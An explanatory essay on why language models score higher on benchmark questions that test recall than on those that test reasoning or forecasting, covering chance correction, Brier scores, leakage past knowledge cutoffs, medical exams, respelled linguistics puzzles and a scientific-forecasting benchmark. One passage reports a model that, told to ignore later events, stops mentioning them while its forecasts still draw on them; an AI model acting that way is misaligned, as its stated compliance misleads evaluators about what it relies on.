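# Retrieval versus prediction gaps in language-model benchmarks: why models can find facts yet fail to reason from them

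## What counts as retrieval and what counts as prediction?

Some benchmark questions test retrieval by asking for a fact that somebody has already written down. Others test prediction by asking what follows from such facts, for example how an experiment will come out or whether an event will happen. Language models often score much higher on retrieval questions. The retrieval-prediction gap is the difference in scores that remains after allowing for guessing and answer format.

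Suppose a model has stored the facts that a liver enzyme clears drug A from the blood and that drug B blocks that enzyme. Naming the enzyme that clears A is a retrieval task, and so is saying what B does to the enzyme, because the model only has to produce a stored fact. Saying what happens to the level of A in a patient who also takes B is a prediction task, provided the answer cannot be looked up. The model has to combine the two facts to work out that B leaves less working enzyme, so A clears more slowly and its level in the blood rises.

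The proviso matters because real examples tend not to meet it. The antibiotic clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down the cholesterol drug simvastatin. Taking both drugs raises a patient's exposure to simvastatin about tenfold, according to *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction*. A pharmacology student could work out from the mechanism that exposure would rise, but a language model probably doesn't need to, since published studies report the result. Answering the same question about two new compounds would be prediction.

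*ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem, using 1,900 approved drugs. In its hardest setting, neither drug in a test pair appears in any interaction in the benchmark's training data. A small language model fine-tuned on the task identified 89–93% of the recorded interactions when an accompanying database showed an enzyme, transporter or target linking the two drugs, and 40–62% when it showed no link. These figures don't account for false alarms. Most models have already seen approved drugs in their training text, so some of this performance could still be memory, but Liang and colleagues found no advantage for older drugs, which have had more time to appear in text.

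### Where the facts are and what can follow from them

A model can find a fact in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in a document pasted into the prompt, or on the web if it has a search tool. Facts stored in the weights are called parametric knowledge. Skill at one kind of retrieval does not guarantee skill at another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on each. Claude 4.5 Opus got 31% on questions it had to answer from its weights and 73% with web search, while Gemini 3 Pro got 76% and 84%. The two tests use different questions, so Claude's 42-point difference does not measure how much search helps, and both models are now about a year old.

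Inference also comes in three kinds, all present in the drug example. We can deduce from the stated facts that B raises the level of A, as long as nothing else makes up for the blocked enzyme. We can only estimate how much the level rises, because nobody has observed it. If the enzyme accounts for 90% of A's clearance and B blocks it completely, clearance falls to a tenth and exposure rises tenfold. In real patients the block is partial and other routes partly compensate, so the figure stays uncertain until someone runs the trial. Whether a regulator will add a warning to A's label by next June is a forecast, because it depends on decisions that people have not yet made and that pharmacology alone can't predict.

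Retrieval and prediction are best read as two ends of a scale, because most questions mix retrieval and inference. To say what B does to A, for example, a model must still recall both facts about the enzyme. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the difference as one of degree, depending on how much a model must transform the information it recalls.

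Some benchmarks are close to pure retrieval. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) includes questions such as how many consonant sounds the letters d and h stand for in the Kiswahili word *fedha*. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues designed it as a retrieval test and regard knowing such facts as necessary but not sufficient for writing children's reading material.

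The same question can also be closer to retrieval or to prediction, depending on the passage in the prompt and what the model already remembers. In *Inferential Question Answering*, Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking which Spanish-speaking footballer holds the most titles. If the passage names Lionel Messi as the most decorated player, the model can copy the answer. If it mentions only an Argentine who played for Barcelona and won the World Cup and several Ballons d'Or, the model has to work out who that is. A model that already remembers the answer needs no passage, so for their test set Mozafari and colleagues kept only questions that six small models had all failed without help.

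### Answer formats

Benchmark questions can be multiple-choice, free-response or numerical, with numerical answers counted as correct if they are close enough. The format changes the score even when the fact being tested stays the same. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on news from the previous day or so. They asked one day's questions, from April 2026, in both multiple-choice and free-response form. The chatbots got 87% right with five options and 70–71% right without them.

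Answer options help a model because it can sometimes pick out a right answer that it could not have produced. The options alone can even be enough to identify the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, about four times the chance rate.

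Numerical answers pose a different problem because nobody can say in advance how often guesses will be counted as correct. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked models to recall companies' quarterly earnings per share and accepted answers within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was wider. For a company with steady earnings, last quarter's number would often pass. To account for this, they gave the same questions to an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and used its results as the baseline.

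### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasting questions usually ask for a probability, and the most common way to grade it is the Brier score. If *p* is the forecast probability of "yes" and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is (*p* − *y*)², and lower is better. Suppose a model says 80% on each of ten questions and eight of the events happen. Those eight score 0.04 each and the other two score 0.64 each, so the average is 0.16. Saying 100% every time would have scored 0.20, and saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

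This model also has perfect calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But calibration alone is weak evidence of knowledge. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecast is more useful but worse calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won when the forecast gave each of them 10%. The Brier score, where lower is better, favors the informed forecast, which scores 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the uniform one.

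Both of those figures look much better than 0.16 only because nearly all the answers in the conclave are "no". A forecaster who always states the true base rate *b* gets an average Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. Brier scores from two sets of questions are therefore hard to compare unless the base rates are similar.

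### Knowledge cutoffs and leakage

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Forecasting tests rely on it because the model's weights should not contain the outcomes of later events. The cutoffs that developers often publish are only a rough guide. Li and colleagues measured actual cutoffs by asking models about financial facts from each month up to September 2026 and finding when accuracy settled at a lower level. For Claude Haiku 5.5 that was June 2026, the month its developer states. GPT-5.6 Sol also reached its lower level in June 2026, although its stated cutoff is 16 February. A model's reliable knowledge can also end before the stated date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that it ended in September 2023 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024.

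Leakage means that information about the answer reaches the model, so that a supposed prediction is really recall. The risk is greatest when researchers test forecasters on events that have already happened, which they do to avoid waiting months for results. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages about 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using a filter meant to exclude pages published after each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page gave the answer outright. Some old pages had since been updated, and others carried new headlines in a sidebar.

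El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes/no questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 when it used only clean pages, barely better than answering 50% every time. Its score was 0.108 when it used pages with strong hints or outright answers. The second score alone would make a fairly weak forecaster look skilled.

Better filtering helps reduce leakage through search. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a filter that let through 21 leaks among 1,377 results but also discarded 577 clean ones. Leakage through the model's weights is harder to stop by instruction. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that a model told to ignore later events can avoid mentioning them while its forecasts still benefit from them. It is safer to use models whose training cutoff falls before the events, preferably by a few months.

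Even the choice of question can give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question written in 2021 and put to a model in 2025: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question can already be graded in 2025, the answer must be no.

Stored outcomes do not contaminate every task equally. Past the boundary that Li and colleagues measured, Sol's recall of earnings fell from 87% to 31%, a drop 47 points larger than the older model's on the same questions. But when Sol forecast earnings from documents available at the time, its error did not grow measurably relative to the older model's. Four models, including Sol, did worse on average past their boundaries when ranking US stocks and funds by expected return, as one would expect if they had been drawing on remembered prices.

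### Why raw scores cannot be subtracted

Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option retrieval test and 60% on a yes/no prediction test. Blind guessing would earn 25% on the first and 50% on the second, so the model beats chance by 45 points on retrieval but only 10 on prediction. The 10-point gap between the raw scores understates this difference.

The usual correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. Let *k* be the share of questions it knows, *c* the chance level and *s* the score. The model gets *k* right from knowledge and a fraction *c* of the rest by luck, so *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Solving for *k* gives

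(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Correcting for chance turns the 70% into (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60 and the 60% into (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20. The gap is now 0.40, four times the raw difference of 0.10. The correction can also remove a gap. Scores of 75% on four-option questions and 83% on yes/no questions both become about two thirds.

Versions of this formula are common. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand the arts, applies it to each question, so a wrong answer among four options scores −1/3. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) examined six benchmarks from a public leaderboard and found a guessing correction already built into four of them. Anyone using published scores risks correcting for guessing twice unless they check whether the scores already include a correction.

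The correction's weak point is that it assumes blind guessing. With web search switched off, the news chatbots still got 51–61% on five-option questions about events after their cutoffs, where chance is 20%, presumably because they could rule out some options as implausible. The correction doesn't remove that advantage. It lowers their multiple-choice score from 87% to about 84%, which closes only about 3 points of the 16-point gap with free response.

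The value of *c* can also be uncertain. A score of 70% on MMLU-Pro becomes 0.67 if chance is 10%, but 0.49 if *c* is set to 41%, the score Chandak and colleagues' model got when given only the answer options. That 41% is probably too high for an ordinary model, because they trained theirs to exploit the options. Without that training, the same model scored 23%.

The most trustworthy comparisons use retrieval and prediction questions that have the same format and similar difficulty. Item response theory, a statistical model of the pattern of right and wrong answers, can help estimate how difficult each question is.

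### Rival explanations for a gap

If a model still does worse after these corrections when asked what B does to the level of A, one possible cause is failed recall. The model has encoded the fact that the enzyme clears A but does not produce it when the question mentions only blood levels. In that case, putting the fact in the prompt should correct the answer.

If a model still answers wrongly with both facts in the prompt, the more likely explanation is that it failed to combine them. Experimenters can test whether a model uses a fact it has been given by removing that fact. Liang and colleagues masked the enzyme or other link between two drugs, and the language models they had trained on the task changed their predictions sharply. Several other systems that also had the link in their input hardly changed their predictions, so they could not have been relying on it much.

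The outcome may also be uncertain even given all the facts anyone has. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster will say 80%, but the event will still fail to happen one time in five, and the forecaster's Brier score will average 0.16. Retrieval has no such limit, so even a flawless reasoner would do worse on prediction than on retrieval.

Faulty measurement can also create or hide a gap. The gap looks larger than it is when the answer options in a retrieval test give away the correct answers, and smaller when outcomes leak into a forecasting test. Errors in either test's answer key cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

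## Do scores fall when one benchmark's questions are sorted into recall and reasoning?

Models score lower on reasoning questions than on recall questions when researchers pool several benchmarks, but most of the gap disappears within each benchmark. The main evidence comes from medicine, where exams mix factual questions with patient cases. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, sorted the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks into "knowledge" and "reasoning" and tested the same models on both. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained for medical reasoning, got 56.9% of the knowledge questions right and 44.8% of the reasoning questions.

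Two of the poisoning questions show the difference. The knowledge question asks which element causes a livestock disease called blind staggers. The reasoning question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor, with narrowed pupils and wheezing, and asks for the best treatment. The solver has to work out that the mechanic has probably been exposed to a pesticide and then recall the antidote. The reasoning question is closer to the prediction end of the scale, but it isn't pure prediction because it has a recorded answer that a model may have seen in training.

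### How Thapa and colleagues sorted the questions

Thapa and colleagues describe their method in an earlier version of the paper, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025). They trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to label questions as recall or reasoning, using the expert labels in MedXpertQA, a hard benchmark. On 100 held-back questions, split evenly between the two types, PubMedBERT matched the existing labels 81% of the time and a medical expert matched them 79% of the time. On another 100 questions, from the other benchmarks, PubMedBERT and the expert agreed 85% of the time.

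A much simpler classifier that only counted words still matched 72% of the labels, because reasoning questions tend to be longer. Length seems to mislead PubMedBERT too. One question gives a paragraph of history and laboratory results for a woman with signs of diabetes, then asks for the right screening test for kidney disease. The expert labeled it knowledge, but PubMedBERT labeled it reasoning. Another question describes in two lines a boy with bleeding joints whose uncles have the same problem, and asks which clotting factor he lacks. PubMedBERT labeled this one knowledge, though the expert considered it reasoning.

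The classifier put 32.8% of the 12,609 questions in the reasoning group. The share ranged from 4% in PubMedQA, which draws on research abstracts, to 98% in MedBullets, a set of clinical cases. In MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the US licensing exam, it was 65%. The overall figure depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. MedMCQA, built from Indian entrance exams, supplies a third of all the questions, and only 9% of its questions count as reasoning.

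### Most of the gap comes from one hard benchmark

Every model in the table below scored lower on the reasoning questions than on the recall questions. The last column gives each model's overall score when its answer began with a misleading statement, a test described further down.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Overall | Overall, misleading opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% | 36.0% | 44.4% | 29.3% |
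| MedReason-8B | 54.9% | 41.2% | 50.4% | 24.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 56.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 68.2% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 71.7% | 68.0% |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% | 74.4% | 74.3% |

Thapa and colleagues also report scores for each benchmark separately, and these look very different. On MedQA, HuatuoGPT-o1 got 71% of the knowledge questions and 71% of the reasoning questions right. On MedXpertQA, it got 15% and 17%. It did at least as well on reasoning as on knowledge in 8 of the 11 benchmarks, and the other three each have very few questions of one type (7, 15 and 32).

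The pooled gap arises because MedXpertQA is very hard and supplies 40% of the reasoning questions but 9% of the knowledge questions, so it lowers the reasoning average much more. Without MedXpertQA, HuatuoGPT-o1 scores 61% on knowledge and 64% on reasoning, and o4-mini scores 81% and 86%. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups shrinks or reverses when the data are split by a third factor.

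Dropping a benchmark throws away data, so it's better to keep all 11 and weight the knowledge questions to match the mix of benchmarks in the reasoning questions. With this weighting, HuatuoGPT-o1's knowledge score falls from 57% to 43%, slightly below its 45% on reasoning. For o4-mini, both scores are 69%.

Labeling errors could make a real gap look smaller. If 19% of the questions in each group belong in the other, the measured gap is 0.81 − 0.19 = 62% of the true one. But a true gap of 12 points would still be measured as about 7, so labeling errors alone probably don't explain why the gap disappears.

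Inference may still be harder for models than recall. Exam writers may aim for similar difficulty across a whole test, which would make their factual questions more obscure. A long patient description also contains clues that a one-line question lacks. But the 12-point gap is mostly a difference between benchmarks, and it is weak evidence that models have a particular problem with reasoning.

### Misleading openings and further training

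Thapa and colleagues also tested whether models could recover from a bad start. They began each model's answer with a statement such as "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong option and an expression of doubt, and let the model continue. They used a retrained version of MedReason because the original's training data included some benchmark questions. Averaged over three wordings, MedReason's score fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, while o4-mini's barely changed. MedReason's score ranged from 17% to 31% depending on the wording.

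Thapa and colleagues conclude that scores fall more on reasoning questions than on knowledge questions. For MedReason this is true only in relative terms. It lost 59% of its reasoning score and 49% of its knowledge score, but this was 24 percentage points on reasoning and 27 on knowledge. HuatuoGPT-o1 did lose more points on reasoning, about 10 compared with 7 on knowledge. The test seems mainly to measure how readily a model accepts a suggested answer, since models also missed knowledge questions they could otherwise answer.

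Further training made models much more resistant to misleading openings. Thapa and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 23,000 worked medical solutions, a quarter of them altered to begin with a wrong guess. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on about 7,500 hard reasoning questions. The resulting model, BioMed-R1-8B, scored 58.6% normally and 56.4% after a misleading opening, a drop of 2.2 points compared with Llama's 15 in the same test.

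The training raised the knowledge score from 48.4% to 63.3% and the reasoning score from 36.0% to 49.2%, so the pooled gap went from 12 points to 14. A control experiment suggests that the two groups of questions don't require very different skills. In runs that used the worked solutions but not the altered openings, subsequent reinforcement learning on hard reasoning questions brought the reasoning score to 49.0%, while using hard knowledge questions instead brought it to 48.7%.

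### Why comparing different tests is weaker evidence

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 39 clinical benchmarks, reports a much larger gap. Leading models score 84–90% on tests of medical knowledge but 45–69% on tests of clinical practice. Among the practice tests, scores are 46% on DiagnosisArena, which uses difficult cases from medical journals; 60% on HealthBench, which uses simulated conversations; and 70% on MedAgentBench, which sets tasks in a simulated patient-record system.

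These comparisons change several things at once:

- **The model.** The practice scores come from o3-mini, o3 and Claude 3.5 respectively, while the best scores listed for two of the main knowledge tests come from GPT-4.
- **The format and scoring rule.** Most of the knowledge tests are multiple-choice, and DiagnosisArena asks for a free-text diagnosis. Format alone cost the news chatbots described earlier about 16 points. HealthBench awards points against criteria written by physicians, so its 60% is not a share of correct answers.
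- **The difficulty.** Practicing physicians averaged 20% on the DiagnosisArena cases, less than half the model's score. A score of 46% there may be more impressive than 85% on a licensing exam.

The review's categories don't match Thapa and colleagues' either. Gong and colleagues class MedQA as a knowledge test and use it as their example of factual retrieval, but Thapa and colleagues' classifier labeled 65% of its questions as reasoning. The review also classes MedXpertQA as a knowledge test, though that benchmark accounts for most of the pooled reasoning gap.

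Even the 84–90% range is uncertain. The review's table of best scores lists 78.6% for MedQA and 72.4% for MedMCQA, which are not far above the MedAgentBench score. Gong and colleagues report "low certainty" in comparisons across benchmarks, but they state their conclusions much more confidently.

Sorting questions within one test avoids most of these problems because the model, the scoring rule and usually the format stay the same, though the questions still differ in difficulty. Thapa and colleagues' pooled figures fall between the two designs because they come from the same models but combine easy and hard benchmarks.

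Gong and colleagues also cite a comparison closer to a single task. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% when models read a case summary to 62.7% when they got the information through a conversation with the patient. That drop may reflect trouble gathering the facts as much as trouble reasoning from them.

### Respelled language puzzles

Using each question as its own control reduces the difficulty problem. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A puzzle gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations. The solver works out the rules from these and uses them to translate new examples. Students need no knowledge of the language, but a model that has already learned it can skip the reasoning.

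Khouja and colleagues first removed the language's name and any cultural details that might identify it. They then listed the letters and letter combinations that act as single units, and wrote rules for which units in each puzzle could be swapped without breaking its logic. Finally, they generated up to six random respellings per puzzle and applied each to both the questions and the answers. A model's answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

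In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* or *-sız*, depending on the last vowel of the word. *Tuz* means "salt" and *tuzsuz* means "without salt". If a respelling turns *t* into *k*, *s* into *p*, *z* into *m* and *u* into *ı*, these become *kım* and *kımpım*. Knowing Turkish no longer helps much, but the solver can still find the rule linking the suffix to the vowel before it. Swapping vowels at random could destroy that rule, so Khouja and colleagues kept together the pairs of vowels that take the same suffix. They also left names unchanged, along with borrowed words that might help a human solver.

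The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles and 0.48 on the respelled ones, where 1 means every answer is correct. The top model, GPT-5, scored 0.81 on the easiest respelled puzzles and about 0.31 on the hardest. Models did considerably better with thinking, which is text they generate before the final answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the respelled puzzles with thinking and 0.30 without.

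A further test confirmed that models can score points on the original puzzles by using stored knowledge. Khouja and colleagues removed the examples needed to solve each puzzle, so that reasoning alone could not give the answer. GPT-4o still scored 0.08 on the original puzzles, compared with 0.02 on the respelled ones. In one case, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without the examples.

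### Does respelling make the puzzles harder?

Strange spellings may be harder to work with even for a solver who never knew the language. Khouja and colleagues had two International Linguistics Olympiad medalists check a sample, and both confirmed that the same steps still solved the puzzles, though those steps could have become harder to carry out.

They therefore ran a randomized trial with 172 people who spoke only English, using six of the easier puzzles. People given respelled versions scored 5.8 points lower, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). On the same six puzzles, the average model's score fell by about 8.6 points, but scores for models trained to think before answering fell by 5.8, the same drop as in humans.

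This result partly supports the objection. The participants had no prior knowledge of the languages that respelling could hide, so their lower scores suggest that respelling itself adds some difficulty. If it lowered models' scores by the same amount across the whole benchmark, it would account for about half of the 11-point fall. The estimate is imprecise, though, and respelling may affect hard puzzles differently from easy ones.

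Language models may also struggle because they read text in chunks of letters, called tokens, which they learn from ordinary spelling. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, by making it read the puzzles letter by letter or with dashes between letters. Neither change improved its scores, and they conclude that tokens alone don't explain the fall. But Aya scored only 0.087 on the original puzzles, and adding dashes shrank its fall from 0.037 to 0.006, mostly by lowering the original score. Part of the original spelling's advantage may therefore come from familiar tokens.

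Their best reply to the objection that respelling only makes the text look strange is that the drop in scores depends on the language. Among the hardest puzzles, respelling lowered scores more when the language had more speakers and so probably more training text. Averaged across models, scores fell by 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and by 0.57 on the Italian one. Strange-looking text alone would give little reason for this pattern, although familiar tokens could again contribute.

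Scores probably fell mainly because the models had relied on what they knew about the languages, rather than on memorized answers. On five puzzles from 2025 that were not yet online, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score still fell from 0.25 to 0.20 and GPT-4o's from 0.16 to 0.09.

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports larger score drops from rewording logic questions, averaging 41–49% of the original score across four kinds of task. One rewording replaces the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Because this adds a decoding step, the drop can't all come from losing a shortcut.

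### Have newer models narrowed these gaps?

Among the general-purpose models that Thapa and colleagues tested, the stronger ones had smaller pooled gaps: about 15 points for GPT-4o, 11 for DeepSeek-R1 and 8 for o4-mini. These models are now old, as is GPT-5, the top scorer in the LINGOLY-TOO results. It appears that neither test has any published scores for models released in 2026.

Indirect evidence suggests that current models would score higher on the respelled puzzles. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a capability index, which rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The ARC-AGI tests are more relevant because, like the respelled puzzles, they ask models to infer unfamiliar rules, using visual puzzles that require little stored knowledge. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model, released in July, scored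 97.5% on the first version, 90.4% on the second, and 30.2% on the third, which puts models in interactive environments. The 30.2% was the highest score on the third version at the time.

A higher score on respelled puzzles would not necessarily mean a smaller fall, since newer models have probably also learned more about the original languages. Measuring the fall would require running the newer models on both the original and respelled puzzles.

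## Can models that know the science predict what research will find?

Models can predict some research findings. Given a research problem and four possible mechanisms, a strong model from early 2026 usually picks the one that later research reported. The same model can barely distinguish real results from altered ones, and it is bad at dating discoveries.

Research that comes out after a model's knowledge cutoff tests prediction more cleanly than the medical questions and language puzzles described so far, which all had recorded answers. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, CUSP, built from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. Most are papers in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell*, and the rest are prominent AI papers and record scores on AI benchmarks. Wu and colleagues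 conclude that models are much better at reasoning about established science than at forecasting new science. Their results show a gap, but some of the scores behind it depend heavily on how they wrote the questions.

### How CUSP turns a paper into questions

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o split each abstract into a problem, a method and a result, leaving out new names that would give the paper away. GPT-4o then wrote up to four types of question about it:

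- Mechanism questions describe the problem and ask which of four technical approaches is most likely to solve it by a given month.
- Design questions give only the problem and ask for a method. Another model grades the proposal from 0 to 10.
- Yes/no questions ask whether a result will appear by a given month. The answer is "yes" for the real result and "no" for an altered version of it.
- Date questions ask for the month and year of the result. An answer that is *d* months out scores e^(−0.1*d*), so one month out scores 0.90 and a year out scores 0.30.

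A different model, Grok-3, weeded out faulty questions, which left 17,429. The table shows how six models scored on events after their own cutoffs.

| Model | Cutoff | Mechanism | Design (0–10) | Yes/no | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 79.2% | 5.04 | 49.1% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jan 2025 | 69.9% | 4.02 | 52.6% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | Jul 2024 | 58.9% | 4.18 | 48.0% | 10 months late |
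| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | 53.0% | 3.26 | 51.9% | 26 months late |
| gpt-oss-20b | Jun 2024 | 46.6% | 3.86 | 52.6% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | Dec 2023 | 43.4% | 3.49 | 45.3% | 4 months late |

Correcting for chance makes the contrast starker. GPT-5.4's mechanism score becomes 0.72, and its yes/no score becomes roughly zero.

### A discovery about opioids

Morphine and fentanyl relieve pain by activating the mu opioid receptor, a protein on nerve cells, but they also slow breathing. The receptor signals through a partner protein that binds and releases a small molecule called GTP. In December 2025, a paper reported two drugs that promote the release of GTP much more than its binding. In mice, barely effective doses of such a drug made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better and for longer, without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart.

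GPT-5.4's cutoff was four months earlier. Asked whether anyone would show this by December 2025, it answered "no" because such a specific finding was unlikely by then. On the mechanism question, it rejected two options for sensible pharmacological reasons, then chose drugs that activate the receptor's downstream signal only weakly, when the correct option was drugs that favor GTP release. It predicted the discovery would come in November 2029, which is 47 months late and scores about 0.01. For the design question, it proposed building a detailed statistical model of the receptor and using it to generate new drugs.

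GPT-5.4 clearly had the relevant pharmacological knowledge and still missed the discovery, which is the pattern Wu and colleagues describe. But its "no" was a reasonable forecast, because most findings this specific don't appear by any particular month, and CUSP includes this one only because it did.

The altered question is more troubling. GPT-5.4 had to predict whether a method would show the preference for GTP release *without* strengthening or prolonging opioid pain relief in mice. It answered "yes", and the answer key has "no". But a different drug or dose could easily show the preference without the effect. The paper doesn't report such a result, but that doesn't show that nobody obtained one.

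### Choosing a mechanism is prediction too

The 79% score for choosing mechanisms measures prediction, as the 49% score does, because the events came after the model's cutoff and neither answer was available to look up. GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on mechanisms from before its cutoff and 79% on those from after it, so memory of the papers probably contributed little.

The mechanism questions are easier because each one states the outcome that the method must achieve, so the model only has to recognize the right method among four options. The wording of the options could also contain clues, because GPT-4o based the correct one on a real abstract but invented the other three. An options-only test like the one Chandak and colleagues ran on MMLU-Pro would show how much those clues help.

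When models have no options to choose from, they rarely propose the method that researchers actually used. The design score averages four ratings, and only one of them, alignment, measures the match with the real method. GPT-5.4 scored 3.3 out of 10 for alignment, where 3 to 4 means roughly the right area without the key details. Its proposals were much more technically detailed than GPT-4o's (6.2 versus 2.9) but only slightly closer to the real method (3.3 versus about 2.2).

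A low alignment rating isn't always a failure, because several methods can solve the same problem. The grading is also noisy. On 60 answers, the correlation between the grading model's scores and those of human experts was only 0.34.

Some of GPT-5.4's predictions did come close. Asked how a model might generate whole software projects from scratch by September 2025, it proposed having the model maintain a graph of requirements, files, dependencies and tests, and write the code from that graph. The real paper used a very similar planning graph, and the answer scored 8 for alignment.

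### Why the yes/no scores are near chance

Models also do poorly on events from before their cutoffs, so the difficulty isn't only with predicting the future. GPT-5.4 got about 50% on those events too. It may have failed to recall the papers from descriptions that leave out their names, or the altered questions may be flawed. There is evidence for both explanations.

GPT-4o made the altered questions by raising a number in the result or adding a condition. One paper reported a one-micrometer-thick film that reduces electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels. The altered question asks whether a method will reach 75 decibels at that thickness. GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 64% of the real questions and 60% of the altered ones, so it barely distinguished between the two.

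Even a perfect forecaster could struggle with these yes-or-no questions. Suppose the real result has a 10% chance of appearing by the given month and the altered one has a 5% chance. The best answer to both questions is "no", which is wrong for the real result and right for the altered one. Asking for probabilities instead would show that the forecaster knew which result was more likely.

GPT-5.4 still answered "yes" far more often than such a forecaster would. It was also badly calibrated on yes/no questions, where its stated confidence averaged 70% but it got only half right. On mechanism questions, its confidence was 85% and its accuracy 82%.

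Wu and colleagues also point out that every model did worse than always answering "no", which would score 57%. This is mostly because altered questions outnumber real ones by 3,656 to 2,755. With the two groups weighted equally, all six models score between 48% and 52%, and always answering "no" scores 50%. The models are therefore near chance, but not meaningfully worse than always answering "no".

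The clearest sign of trouble with the altered questions is that GPT-5.4's yes/no score on a sample of 500 events rose only from 50% to 60% when it could search the web freely. With free search, models can find the paper itself, so the task becomes retrieval. In one case, GPT-5.4 found a paper on metal catalysts and answered "yes" to an altered question that specified particles smaller than two nanometers. The correct answer is listed as "no" because that limit isn't in the abstract. But according to the abstract, the theory covers nanoparticles and single atoms, so "yes" may well be right.

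GPT-4o reached 78% with the same open search, so bad questions can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4 seems to have too often accepted a paper on the right topic as confirmation, which is a failure to check details rather than to forecast.

### Why the dates come out late

On average, all six models predicted that events would happen later than they did. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward expecting slow progress, but the way they chose the events would make any forecaster look somewhat late. A forecaster in August 2025 might correctly expect a hundred discoveries spread over the next five years. CUSP includes only those that had happened by March 2026. The forecaster would look late on most of these, because the discoveries that took longer than expected are missing.

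The wording adds to the problem. A typical question asks when "you predict a method will be developed", which implies that the method doesn't exist yet. A model that answers on that assumption will give a date after its cutoff, even for a paper in its training data. That date will be closer to the truth for recent events than for old ones, which would explain why date scores were higher, not lower, for events after the cutoff. DeepSeek R1 scored about 0.15 on events before its cutoff and 0.33 on events after it.

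Llama 3.3 got the best date score, 0.50, although it was the weakest model on mechanisms. Many of its guesses fell around mid-2025, which happens to be well inside the period CUSP covers.

Wu and colleagues compare the models with a baseline that always predicts the average date of the events after the model's cutoff. On GPT-5.4's events, the baseline scores 0.857 and the model scores 0.270. But computing that average requires knowing the answers. GPT-5.4's events all fall between September 2025 and March 2026, so a constant guess of December 2025 is never more than three months off. A real forecaster would not know that the window closes in March. On GPT-4o's events, which span 27 months, the same baseline scores only 0.578.

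A question about the real future avoids the closed window. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, was 79.6%. Wu and colleagues asked the six models when the best score would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that mark in May, earlier than all six had predicted. This supports the idea that models underestimate progress, but it is only one example, from a field that moves unusually fast.

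### Knowledge gap or forecasting gap?

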